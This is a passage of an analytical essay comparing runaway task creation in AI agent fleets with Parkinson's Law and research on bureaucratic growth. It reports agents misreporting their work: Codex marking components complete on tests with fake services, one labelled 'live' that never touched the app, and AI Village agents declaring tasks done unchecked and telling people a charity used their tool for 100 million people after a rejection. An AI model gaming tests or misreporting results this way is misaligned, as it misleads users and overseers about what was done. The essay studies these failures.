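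The best fit is another user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*. The user describes long programming jobs that begin with a concrete goal, something a person should be able to do in the finished application. Codex plans the work and hands parts to subagents. Reviewing agents find unusual situations the code does not handle. Codex adds checks and tests for them, the tests pass, and it declares the component complete. Another reviewer then finds a new internal problem, and the cycle starts again.

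When the user finally ran the application normally, it failed. Codex treated the failure as one more narrow defect and wrote another batch of tests. By then there were hundreds, and the ones the user inspected used fake services and fixed responses. One had "live" in its name but never contacted the application.

The tasks differ each time, so this is not a retry loop. A new finding leads to a fix, the fix to a review, and the review to the next finding. If each review turns up one new fix on average, the chain is at the threshold of R = 1. The tasks no longer come from the original request, and the person who made it still has an application that does not run. By the user's account, then, both the continuation condition and the value condition hold.

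The user supports the account with counts from local files. Fifteen main jobs had gone through 912 compactions, and one job with 36 compactions contained messages from 58 different subagent roles. These counts indicate that the jobs were long and involved many agents, but they don't measure how many findings each review produced or how many were worth fixing. The user could not publish the logs because they contained private code. Reviewers do find real faults, and an application can need all those repairs and still fail for another reason. The proposed cause, that compaction pushes recent findings ahead of the original goal, is plausible, but the post includes no comparison with jobs that ran without compaction.

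### Which cases get reported

Set side by side, the cases show almost no relation between cost and closeness to the definition.

| Case | Reported cost | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface check in Codex | About $78,000, estimated | Scope expansion, possibly task multiplication |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Retry loop |
| Journalist's data project | Just under $500 | Repetition of one job |
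| Relay between Ash and Flux | About 60,000 tokens | Conversation loop |
| Queue of 47 tasks | None given | Task multiplication or circular delegation |
| Codex review cycle | None given | Task multiplication |

One reason may be that people notice a case when it costs money. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from working deployments, which covers token overruns, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. All of these eventually show up on an invoice or against a spending limit, while an agent that writes a plausible but useless page of documentation for a few cents does not. The two cases closest to the definition were noticed because the systems' owners were waiting for a result that had not arrived.

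People also publish such cases for different reasons. The forum user wanted help, Warhol's newsletter sells a toolkit, and Churchill's company uses the accounting story to explain how it runs its own agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one successful attack is enough to show one. They conclude that all four of their attempts led to disproportionate use of resources. That is hard to reconcile with the first attempt, in which Ash checked its files for about three minutes and stopped.

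Ordinary successes are recorded even less often, though some are published. In *Moonlight & Mayhem*, Willison (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a single prompt for a game about thieving raccoons. The interface check had escalated to this same mode, which Willison says makes "aggressive use of sub-agents". It produced a working game, better than the one a rival model had made from the same prompt. High spending can also be deliberate. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* presents a sum more than 16 times that of the interface check as the price of large-scale programming with agents.

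Nobody has published how many requests ran without incident, so the reported cases don't show how common failures are. Even a fleet with R below 1 would occasionally produce a very long chain of tasks. With Poisson offspring and R = 0.9, about one external task in 31,000 leads to a chain of 827 or more tasks, including the original. A tool that handled a million such requests would therefore produce about 30 chains at least as long as the one in the interface check, all of which would end on their own.

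Quiet waste, by contrast, is hard to notice. Suppose the online shop's fleet has run at R = 0.8 since its first day and none of the internal tasks has been useful. The shop then pays for five tasks whenever a customer asks for one. But the bill is about the same every month, the backlog stays short and customers get their answers. The owner has never seen a cheaper month, so would probably assume this is the normal price of running agents.

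## What research on bureaucratic growth found

People suspected government offices of making their own work long before AI agents existed, and the offices kept staff records that others can check. The best-known account is an essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson, published in The Economist in November 1955. It is partly a joke and partly an argument from official figures.

### One official becomes seven

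*Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955) begins with the remark that work expands to fill the time available for it. For example, an elderly lady with nothing else to do can spend a whole day sending a postcard to her niece. Many people know only this part of the essay, but the law itself is about staff. Parkinson claims that the number of officials and the amount of work to be done "are not related to each other at all". He derives this from the premises that officials want to multiply subordinates, not rivals, and that officials make work for each other.

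A story illustrates the first premise. A civil servant, A, feels overworked, rightly or wrongly. If he resigned, he would lose his pension, and if he shared the work with a colleague, B, he would have a rival for the next promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single subordinate would soon be almost his equal, while two keep each other in check. When C complains of overwork in turn, A gets him two assistants and has to get D two as well to avoid conflict, so seven officials now do the work A did alone.

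The second premise explains why none of them is idle. A letter arrives, and E decides that it is F's business. F drafts a reply for C, who rewrites it and consults D, who passes it to G. G goes on leave and hands the file to H, who writes a note that goes back through D to C. C revises the draft and gives it to A. A deletes what C and H added, restores F's version and corrects the English. He goes home late, having produced the same reply he would have written without the other six.

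Parkinson's argument depends on both premises. The first alone would add officials with nothing to do, which someone might notice, while the second would keep a fixed staff busy without making it grow. The story also passes the deletion test, though awkwardly. The letter is an external task and its sender gets an answer, but would not notice if the six subordinates disappeared.

### The figures behind the joke

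For evidence, Parkinson turned to the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Dividing the last increase by 14 years gives 5.6% a year. His second example is the Colonial Office, which had 372 officials in 1935, 450 in 1939, 817 in 1943, 1,139 in 1947 and 1,661 in 1954, by which time the empire was shrinking. He leaves out 1939 to 1947 because of the war and finds yearly increases of 5.24% before it and 6.55% after it. All three are simple rates, measured against the staff in the first year, and the equivalent compound rates are 4.2%, 4.9% and 5.5%. The Colonial Office gained 689 of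 its 1,289 additional officials in the years he leaves out.

He then gives a formula for the number of new staff a department will need each year:

x = (2km + p)/n

k is the number of staff who seek promotion by appointing subordinates, m is the hours they spend answering each other's minutes (internal memos), p is the number of years between appointment and retirement, and n is the number of units the department administers, such as ships. The formula is a parody. It adds working hours to years of service, which makes no sense. It also makes recruitment rise as the navy shrinks, so a fall from 62 capital ships to 20 would triple x if nothing else changed. Yet Parkinson says the yearly increase in staff will "invariably" lie between 5.17% and 6.56%, regardless of how much work there is.

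The formula, official A and the claims of statistical proof are satire. The staff counts are data, but Parkinson seems to have misdated the most important one. In March 1924, an MP asked why the Admiralty's staff had risen from 2,072 in July 1914 to 3,569, according to Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament. Parkinson gives exactly 3,569 for 1928, but by then the staff was smaller. Hansard's *Written Answers* (1926) and Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* supply the next two counts in the table below. The last comes from an MP's question in Hansard (1930), which puts the 1914 staff at 2,062 rather than 2,072.

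| Date | Headquarters staff | Increase since 1914 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1924 | 3,569 | 72% |
| January 1926 | 3,289 | 59% |
| October 1927 | 3,195 | 54% |
| November 1930 | 3,032 | 47% |

The staff fell by a tenth between March 1924 and October 1927. If it had kept growing by 5.6% a year, it would have reached about 4,300. By Parkinson's method, the staff grew by 4.1% a year from 1914 to October 1927, which is below the range he says applies to every department.

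His comparison with the dockyards is also doubtful. He takes the gap between 40% and 78% as a sign that administrators multiply about twice as fast as technical staff. But the 1927 answer in Hansard divides the Admiralty's civilian staff into industrial workers and everyone else, and the non-industrial staff grew more slowly at headquarters (53%) than elsewhere (67%).

Parkinson adds that the Admiralty's staff grew from 8,118 in 1935 to 33,788 in 1954. Compared with the 3,569 for 1928, the 1935 figure would mean that the staff more than doubled in seven years, but it probably comes from a wider count. A minister's answer in Hansard (1931) discusses a published total of 7,938 civil staff in January 1930, with a comparable figure of 5,726 before the First World War. If the 1935 figure is on the same basis as the 1930 one, the staff grew by about 2% in five years. The increase after 1935 is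 very large however the staff are counted, but that period includes rearmament and the Second World War.

### What officials might want

Parkinson's officials are after promotion. Later writers gave officials other motives, which lead to different kinds of growth and in some cases to none.

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which a procedure meant to serve a goal becomes the goal. An organisation needs officials who follow its rules dependably, so it trains them to do so and rewards them for it. In time they come to value the rules for themselves and apply them even where they defeat their purpose. This explains why a useless step survives once it is introduced, but not why the number of steps would grow every year.

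The economist Anthony Downs also tried to explain growth, in a theory that he summarised in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and published as a book in 1967. He defines a bureau partly as an organisation that doesn't sell most of its output on a market, so it has no profit figure to show which activities are worth keeping. Some of its officials are "climbers", who seek power, income and prestige and may try to get them by enlarging the jobs they already hold. Others are "conservers", who want security and resist change, or are loyal to a policy, to the organisation or to the country. Bureaus rarely die. As a bureau ages, it becomes more efficient, writes more rules and takes on more functions, but its officials care less about performing those functions well and more about keeping the organisation going.

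Downs also offers a few laws of his own in imitation of Parkinson. One is that any attempt to control a complex organisation tends to create another organisation, such as an office that oversees other agencies' budgets. Another is that requests for a free service always rise until they exhaust the capacity of the agency that provides it. Under this second law, an office could always be busy even if all its work came from outside. Downs presents these ideas as hypotheses, without data.

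*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) presents an early version of the model that appeared in Niskanen's 1971 book. He assumes that salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with a bureau's budget, so officials try to make the budget as large as possible. They can secure a large budget because the bureau offers its whole output for a single sum, which the legislature can only accept or reject. The bureau can therefore expand until the total cost of its output equals the total benefit.

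In Niskanen's numerical example, the public values the Qth unit of a service at 200 − Q, and producing Q units costs 75 + Q/4 per unit. A competitive industry produces 100 units, which cost 10,000 and are worth 15,000 to the public, for a net gain of 5,000. A bureau produces 166.7 units, and the public gains nothing because total cost and total value are both 19,444. The last unit is worth about 33 and adds about 158 to the cost.

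The bureau in Niskanen's model is too large, but it produces only services the public wants to some degree, not internal work in Parkinson's sense. Its output stops at 200 units, where one more would be worth nothing to anyone. Officials can try to raise that limit by promoting their services, and Niskanen expects them to spend a good part of their time doing so, because stronger demand brings a larger budget.

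The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large bureaus. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, treats the books by Downs and Niskanen as the two seminal economic accounts of bureaucracy. His alternative, which he developed further in a 1991 book, is known as bureau-shaping. Much of a department's budget may go straight to contractors, other agencies or people claiming benefits, and an increase in that part does little for senior officials. They would rather have interesting work in a small, prestigious office close to ministers. To get it, they may hand routine work to other bodies, even if their own department shrinks. An official with these preferences might turn down C and D if hiring them meant supervising many routine cases.

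### When promotion makes an office grow

Parkinson's first premise is precise enough to turn into a model, as Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, showed. In each year a subordinate has a probability p of promotion, and each promotion brings in r new subordinates on average. A share γ of officials leave early each year, and the rest retire after a fixed number of years. The number of subordinates then changes each year by the factor

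λ = (1 − γ + (r − 1)p)(1 − q),

where q is the share of subordinates who have reached retirement. The office grows exponentially if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

The condition is easier to understand as an offspring mean, with recruits in place of tasks. Each recruit leads on average to R new recruits, where R is the chance of being promoted at some point in a career, multiplied by r. Suppose that 1% of officials leave each year (the figure Klimek and colleagues use), the rest retire after 40 years, and every promotion brings two subordinates (r = 2). If 5% of subordinates are promoted each year, about 76% of recruits are eventually promoted, so R is 1.53 and the staff grows by nearly 4% a year. If only 2% are promoted each year, 47% of recruits are eventually promoted, so R is 0.94 and the staff shrinks.

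If each promotion adds only one subordinate, R cannot exceed 1 and the office cannot grow, however readily it promotes people. A's department expands because he insists on two subordinates, a detail that reads like one of the essay's jokes.

The model shows what would follow if Parkinson were right about promotion, but Klimek and colleagues did not test whether he was right, because they did not fit it to any department's records. The model also has no variable for work, so it cannot distinguish an office that hires people it needs from one that hires people it doesn't. The paper does use data to examine another of Parkinson's claims, that cabinets with more than about 20 members make bad decisions. Across 197 countries and territories, larger cabinets were associated with lower human development and less political stability. This correlation does not establish that cabinet size caused either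 outcome, and it concerns the size of committees rather than the growth of staff.

### Tests of the budget-maximising official

*Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) presents the first direct tests of Niskanen's theory against public spending. The theory predicts that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that when a service becomes cheaper to provide, its quantity should rise more than proportionally. It also predicts a limit on how strongly public employment can respond to its cost. Existing studies of government activity supported neither prediction.

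These results count against the model as a whole, which also assumes a weak and badly informed legislature. They don't show that officials are indifferent to their budgets, since officials may ask for more every year and not get it.

Ten years later, Blais and Dion (1991) collected appraisals of the theory from a conference in Montreal in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*. One chapter covers budget size and officials' careers, which matters because the theory gives officials a motive only if larger budgets benefit them personally. In another chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet recalls the older view that the public sector grew because societies became richer and wanted social progress, which would mean that the extra work came from outside the bureaucracy. In a reassessment that appeared in a 1996 collection, Niskanen called the general approach of his 1971 book clearly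 incomplete.

### New duties at the Admiralty

Staff numbers may also grow because the job has become more complex or because the law requires more work. The Admiralty gave this explanation repeatedly between 1924 and 1932, and MPs questioned it so often that the arguments on both sides survive in some detail.

In 1924 the minister answering for the Admiralty listed what had changed since 1914. A marriage allowance for sailors and new laws on pensions and unemployment insurance had created work. The department now paid allotments, the part of a sailor's wages that went to his family, every week instead of every month, which meant more than four times as many payments for the same number of men. About 250 people were still handling matters left over from the war, and 65 draughtsmen and others were on loan from the dockyards to design new cruisers. The naval staff, which had hardly existed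 before the war, had also expanded.

By 1930 the list had nine items. In a reply in Hansard (1930), the First Lord of the Admiralty said that the size of the fleet had "only a remote bearing" on the work at headquarters. Ships now had to cope with aircraft, submarines and mines, and they burned oil instead of coal. There were more international conferences to attend. The Admiralty also made torpedoes and the explosive cordite, which it had previously bought from contractors. Making them itself would increase its staff even if the total amount of work in the country stayed the same.

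The leftover war work and the loaned draughtsmen account for 315 of the 1,497 staff the Admiralty had gained by 1924, or about a fifth. Ministers' explanations for the rest are plausible, but they gave no figures for them and had an obvious interest in defending their department.

Parliament's Select Committee on Estimates examined the Admiralty's spending and, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1928), called comparisons between the numbers of staff and sailors misleading. It also concluded that the Admiralty could cut its staff substantially without harming the navy, as a New Zealand newspaper reported in the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928). The two findings are compatible, because headquarters could have had much more to do than in 1914 and still have employed more people than it needed.

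The size of the decline depends heavily on which ships are counted. In the same report, the number of ships in commission or reserve fell from 619 to 394, a drop of 36%. Parkinson's count of capital ships, the largest warships, fell by 68%.

Some of the reasons the Admiralty gave involve internal work. The 1930 list includes closer scrutiny of spending, for which the department had brought in accountants, much as Downs's law about control would predict. In Hansard (1925), a minister explains that planning large reductions in naval spending had given the department "heavy additional work", which delayed cuts to its own staff.

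The clerks are the closest match to Parkinson's second premise. Their number rose 65%, from 829 in August 1914 to 1,366 in April 1932. The official defence in Hansard's *Written Answers* (1932) was that clerks are "ancillary to the higher staff" and had increased in proportion to it. This implies that much of the clerks' work came from other staff, including specialists brought in because of new laws or weapons.

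This multiplication appears to be the kind that stops. If each outside demand on an office creates a few internal jobs, the office will grow when its duties grow and then level off, like a fleet of agents with R below 1. The Admiralty's staff grew by 72% in ten years that included a world war, and then declined. In Hansard's *Admiralty Clerical Staff*, the minister describes a "steady reduction of staff" over the ten years to 1932, with continuous internal investigations looking for further reductions. When an MP asked whether any of the investigators came from outside the Admiralty, the minister said that at present none did.

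Work that has an outside cause is not necessarily valuable, however. Tainter (1988), in *Understanding collapse*, accepts that armed forces become more complex and treats Parkinson's figures as the administrative cost of that complexity. But if rival powers all add weapons and staff in response to one another, each spends more without becoming safer, even if every new post was created because of a real event abroad.

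The evidence that work grows inside an office without any demand from outside is therefore weak. Parkinson's strongest example relies on a misdated figure and describes a department as growing when it was shrinking. Niskanen's predictions failed their first direct test, and even in his model the public wants what the bureau produces. The Admiralty's records better support the narrower claim that outside demands create internal work, some of which may be unnecessary.

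The Colonial Office's growth is harder to explain, because its staff increased by 46% between 1947 and 1954 while colonies were leaving the empire. Preparing a colony for independence may take more officials than governing it, just as planning cuts took staff at the Admiralty. Staff totals can't show whether this happened, because they count officials and not the work they did. To find out, someone would have to follow letters through the office, as Parkinson did with the one that reached A, and note who asked for each step and whether it changed the reply.

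## Why agents might keep making work for each other

In Parkinson's account, an office grows because its officials want subordinates and make work for each other. Agents have no careers, so applying his argument to a fleet of agents requires something other than ambition that drives them to create tasks. Each task or message must also give other agents something to do. The argument needs two more premises, which Parkinson could take for granted in a government department: no dependable signal tells the agents when they have met the goal, and nobody outside the fleet rations the work. If any of these four premises is false, the fleet should run out of tasks, stop at the goal or hit a limit.

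Much of the evidence comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which researchers at AI Digest give agents a shared goal and watch what they do. Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat, email and documents. Each goal lasts one to three weeks. The Village started with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. Because there is no comparison group and the models, hours and rules have all changed, researchers can use the Village to establish that a behavior occurs, but rarely what causes it.

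### Substitutes for ambition

Agents may keep making work for each other because of how they were trained. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that contracts set many of the incentives in a company, while in an agent system this is done by a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour. If training rewards a model for pressing on with hard problems, it might keep going after it has solved them. Opus 4.6, one of the Village's agents, offered a similar explanation, writing "My architecture rewards activity." But this is a guess, because a model can't inspect its own training.

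In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose its own tasks. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all standard exercises in the text that models learn from. Training seems to have influenced which tasks the agent chose, but it kept choosing new ones because the program required a task in every run. A proper test of the training explanation would give the same task list to two versions of the same model, only one of which had been penalised in training for unnecessary work.

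The evidence on prompts is better. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents must find food to survive, live for at most 100 time steps and can spend energy to produce offspring. They can also create "artifacts", short texts such as notes and signposts that stay in the world for others to read. Each run began with 20 agents and ended after 3,000 steps or when no agents were left. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each version five times.

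| Instructions | Artifacts per agent | Average length of run, in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical rules only | 2.33 | 1,589.8 |
| Minimal guidance | 5.31 | 1,671.4 |
| Encouragement to be creative and innovative | 9.62 | 107.8 |

The same model made about four times as many artifacts with the most encouraging prompt as with the bare rules, but its society also died out quickly under that prompt. An agent can take only one action per step, so making an artifact uses a turn it could have used to look for food. In logs labelled by a language model, agents under the creative prompt averaged 4.22 instances of artifact-making, 0.25 of foraging and 0.018 of reproduction. The average run lasted barely longer than a single agent's maximum lifespan, so there can't have been much of a second generation.

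Even with the bare rules, agents made more than two artifacts each. The program gave them the option to make one at every step, which may have been enough to encourage them.

Some operators also have reasons to want more activity. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) collects examples from other news outlets. Some enthusiasts of "tokenmaxxing", slang for competing to use the most tokens, run up bills of more than $150,000 a month. Meta bases its performance reviews partly on how much employees use AI, so an employee there may have a career reason to leave agents running. Parkinson's first premise would then apply again, through the people in charge of the agents.

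An operator's enjoyment can have the same effect. In *Agent Psychosis* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher recalls two months of excessive prompting that produced many tools he hardly used. Each tool was an external task that he requested, so the work could last only as long as he kept asking. An operator who enjoys prompting this much doesn't make a fleet self-perpetuating, but is unlikely to notice if it becomes so.

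### Agents that stop too early

Agents often stop before finishing their work, which they would rarely do if they had a general drive to expand it. Kozobarich reports that Village agents declare tasks complete without checking whether the result is good. When one announces it is wrapping up for the day, others follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggling with a series of short, technically broken sessions, repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent followed detailed instructions reliably but sometimes gave up too soon on vague ones. Shapira and colleagues' OpenClaw agents likewise tended to ask for instructions.

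Newer models still sometimes idle or do busywork. In the AI Digest report *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) recalls that GPT-4o kept falling asleep in the Village in 2025. In 2026, Kimi K2.6 joined a fundraiser in its last days, posted repeatedly on message boards for agents and then waited. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned anything new. This searching was busywork, but it created no tasks for other agents.

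These cases count against the first premise as a claim about agents in general. They are consistent with the narrower claim that particular prompts, programs and operators can push agents to create tasks.

Attempts to stop agents from idling can prompt them to make work. The Village's operators added an automatic nudge that reminds idle agents to carry on. This makes sense when an agent has abandoned unfinished work. In the online shop, though, an agent may be idle simply because no customer has complained, and a nudge would then give it a turn with nothing to do. If the agent can add to the task list, it may well invent a task.

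### When one agent's output becomes another's work

In August 2025, the Village's operators encouraged its agents to think of uses for a tool that let them ask people to do things in the physical world. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 suggested a work of art visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised each other's ideas and added to them. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of local infrastructure, a relay across 24 time zones and a zoomable collage of the world. Another agent, o3, had started on a flowchart with a dashboard and a fallback system for submissions by email.

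Each addition gave a reason for the next, as on the shop's task list. A worldwide hunt needs locations, the locations need codes, and someone has to keep track of the data. The planning also took more than five minutes. According to AI Digest's log of the Village, the agents spent hours on prompt libraries and frameworks for a related photo project. According to another page of the log, they then spent a holiday period building the larger plan, which they called the "Global Data Mosaic". A language model wrote that second summary, which carries a warning about possible errors.

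The episode is imperfect evidence of runaway work because the operators had asked for ideas and told the agents to do as they pleased for the holiday. People in a brainstorming session also add to each other's suggestions, and no customer was waiting for a simpler scavenger hunt.

In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Stanford political scientist Andy Hall describes seeing something similar in a simulated legislature. Agents running on Claude had different goals and personalities and shared a fixed pool of play-money tokens. Their combined demands exceeded the pool, so they had to compromise. They could propose policies, debate, amend and vote. After twelve sessions, their constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and they were spending nearly all their plenary time on procedural amendments. The agents expressed concern that they had created loopholes they could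 no longer track.

Hall had encouraged the agents to design a constitution as they went along, so some of this work was assigned. The two word counts also fit two explanations. The agents may have added about 800 words per session because they had the time, or each amendment may have created a need for more amendments, in which case growth should have accelerated. Only the second explanation would mean that the work was multiplying, and telling them apart would require the constitution's length after every session.

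*TerraLingua* provides data for estimating how much agents prompt one another. Agents made an average of 3.29 artifacts each when they couldn't see existing ones, compared with 5.31 when they could. If the whole difference came from artifacts that inspired others, about 38% of the artifacts made in the second case were inspired by earlier ones. In a simple branching model, that gives an offspring mean of 0.38. The estimate is crude because there were only five runs of each version, agents could still message each other in both, and those that couldn't see artifacts also survived longer. But it is well below the threshold of 1.

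Agents can also produce a huge amount of text without making work for others. During the fundraiser, Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments Tekofsky counts there. Everyone else wrote 190, so Opus's comments can't have prompted many replies from others. Village agents also write onboarding guides that they never show to newcomers, and histories that no one reads.

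A shared task list makes it harder for agents to ignore each other's output, so the second premise is more plausible for fleets like the shop's than for the settings where researchers have observed agents most closely.

### Job titles for agents

Many multi-agent programs copy a company's organisation chart. ChatDev, for example, has agents play executives, programmers, testers and designers. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this imitation is the problem and call the result a "phantom bureaucracy".

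Their example starts with a vague request from a user. The agent playing product manager lacks context about the project's purpose, so it turns the request into a detailed specification of a feature nobody needs. In a human team, a developer who remembers past decisions would object. The developer agent has no such memory, so it accepts the specification and builds the feature well. The testing agent then confirms that the feature works as specified. Each handoff also loses information, because an agent that has read a large amount of code has to summarize it in a few paragraphs for the next agent.

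The argument is a thought experiment with no measurements. The work it describes is useless but doesn't multiply, because the chain has a fixed number of roles and ends with the tester. Another of their examples comes closer to the definition. An agent gets around an error with an odd piece of rounding code. Months later, a second agent with no record of the error assumes the rounding is essential and builds a more complicated workaround on top of it. A third agent could do the same to the second one's code. This can happen without job titles, whenever agents change code whose history they don't know.

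Wang and colleagues propose replacing much of the communication between roles with signals stored in the code repository. A temporary fix would carry a marker whose strength fades once the original fault stops occurring, and an agent that found the faded marker could then remove the fix. This might stop workarounds from piling up. It would also create a new source of internal tasks for the fleet, though each task would leave less code for later agents to interpret.

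They concede that human-like roles make a system easier to interpret and hold accountable, which is the main argument for keeping those roles. A person can step in at the specification, the plan or the test report. The user in their example could have read the specification and rejected the feature before anyone built it. The shop owner might read the page on shipping rules and see that the agent had mistaken a temporary discount for a permanent one.

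This benefit depends on the documents being worth reading and on someone reading them. Ronacher criticises Gas Town and Beads on both counts. He sees people competing to run as many agents as possible with almost no quality control, then having agents write documentation to regain some confidence in the work. He finds that Beads' own documentation reads like low-quality machine output, and he complains of code contributions that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. He was judging both projects from the outside in early 2026, and he gives no count of how many tasks led to others. But he identifies a way for documents to add to the problem, since people who have no time to check the code also have no time to check explanations of it, and agents can always write more.

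### Knowing when the goal is met

An agent with no record of finishing a task may do it again. The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' experiment kept its long-term memory in a file. Sometimes it failed to record that it had completed a task, or recorded the result without the task, and on the next run it proposed the same task again. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. The study describes a single agent and gives no rates, but it suggests that some repeated work has a simple remedy. A shared task list already provides part of that remedy by recording which tasks are closed.

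A record helps less if it is wrong. For a project on global poverty, the Village's agents built a tool that checks which benefits people can claim, and they offered it to charities. Kozobarich reports that Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably automated. This was clear outside feedback that they should stop or try something else, but the agents treated it as proof that the tool was useful and saved this to memory as something to mention in future messages. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

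A missing signal explains the fundraiser less well, because anyone could look up the amount raised. In 2026, the agents collected money for Doctors Without Borders to mark the Village's first anniversary. They worried that people wouldn't trust a campaign run by AI and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." According to Kozobarich, they put more effort into verification than into reaching potential donors. AI Digest's campaign summary lists $510 raised from 17 donors and 29 campaign pages built. The year before, agents had raised about $2,000.

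The lower total doesn't show that verification reduced donations. Tekofsky thinks the main reason was that fewer people were following. The public could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Outreach was also restricted. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), one of the agents mentions a strict rule against unsolicited contact with people. Even so, most of the agents' promotion went to other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. Agents can see from a donation total that they are short of the goal, but not what would help, and it is easier for them to produce another verification page than to find another donor.

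Gemini 3.1 Pro did recognise that agents on social media for AIs were having repetitive, unproductive conversations, and it saved a list of threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, it rewrote the practical note as a dramatic warning about "context collapse within the simulation", but it still stayed away from the threads.

The third premise is weakest for tasks with a definite end. Task 1 is easy to close for good because the shop's customer has either received the right refund or not. "Document how the shop calculates shipping" has no definite end, since the page can always cover one more exception. If tasks further from the original request tend to have vaguer goals, as they do in this example, a chain may become harder to stop as it goes on.

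### Who rations the work

Companies do limit their agents, if only to control spending. mabl (2026), a software company's engineering log, describes hitting a monthly cap on the use of Claude "again". The engineers wondered whether a low cap might be useful because it makes people discuss how they use their tokens, but they mostly couldn't see what was driving consumption. At Uber, engineers had used up the company's AI budget for 2026 by late April, according to a report that Landymore cites. In both cases someone outside was limiting total use, so the fourth premise is false if taken literally. But both limits applied in the same way to a customer's request and to the fifth task that followed from it.

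In two of the experiments, agents could produce more of what grew without using the scarce resource. Hall's agents had to compete for play money but could add to the constitution without spending any. In the main *TerraLingua* runs, food was scarce, but making an artifact used no energy. Under the creative prompt, hunger and old age still ended the activity. A company's agents, by contrast, can neglect useful work and keep running as long as the company pays for them.

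The Village's operators decide how many hours the agents run, so an agent that finishes early still has the rest of the session to fill. Parkinson's example of an elderly lady who has all day to send a postcard is similar, but the agents are also nudged if they stop working.

This may not change much with better models. In a summer 2026 entry in the Village's log, published by AI Digest, a model still mentioned "sprawling documentation empires". The agents were competing to be the best AI assistant, and producing too little may have looked riskier than producing too much.

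### How a fleet differs from an office

Even where all four premises hold, a fleet of agents can grow faster than the Admiralty did, because people can copy an agent in seconds, whereas a department has to recruit each official. Parkinson thought staff would grow by 5% or 6% a year. The interface check in Codex went from one task to 827 in a single job, though the tasks may not have been creating more tasks.

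Stopping an agent is just as easy. It has no job protections, and its removal doesn't have to be permanent. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains that the operators removed o3 after it had spread hallucinated information for months, and that retired agents can return later with their memories intact. The operators could have removed o3 at any time, but first they had to decide that it was doing more harm than good, so the ease of stopping agents limits the damage only if someone is monitoring them.

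Handing over work is comparatively expensive for agents. An official who has worked in a department for years can glance at a file and initial it, but an agent usually has to read the background first. If the shop's coding agent reads 40,000 tokens of code to write a 1,000-token fix, a reviewing agent has to read much the same code to check it properly, so the review costs nearly as much as the fix. This expense might discourage consultation for its own sake if anyone compares the bill with the result. Passing on a short summary is cheaper, but it risks losing the one fact that would have shown the next task to be unnecessary.

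Finally, Parkinson's official appoints two subordinates so that each keeps the other in check, but two copies of the same model may not do that. Fortune (2026) reports on simulated societies of agents, most of which ran on a single model. Agents running on Claude rarely dissented. In the societies running on Gemini and Grok, agents agreed on about 55% to 85% of issues, and the society that mixed models had the most disagreement and substantive debate. How similarly copies choose therefore seems to depend on the model. In a fleet of similar agents, a reviewer may approve a task for the same reason another agent created it.

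Mixing different models doesn't reliably stop agents from overpraising each other's ideas. The agents that turned a scavenger hunt into the Global Data Mosaic came from three companies, and they still called each other's ideas brilliant.

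## What happens when agents judge their own progress

The shop's coding agent finishes task 5, reports that the gift-wrapping fee had the same fault and is now correct, and closes the task. Nobody outside the fleet asked for this work or has looked at the result. The report may well be true, but the owner has no evidence for it beyond what the agents say.

Closing a task matters as much as creating one. If the agents decide what counts as done, internal work can always pass, and the owner sees only a growing number of finished tasks. Someone outside the fleet will sooner or later reject useless work. If an agent wrongly closes a task, other agents then build on unfinished work.

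Some experiments also let agents judge their own progress. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), agents shared a list of 20 subtasks, edited code and ran tests. The agents reported which subtasks they had completed, and the system did not check whether the tests had passed.

### Evidence from inside and outside the fleet

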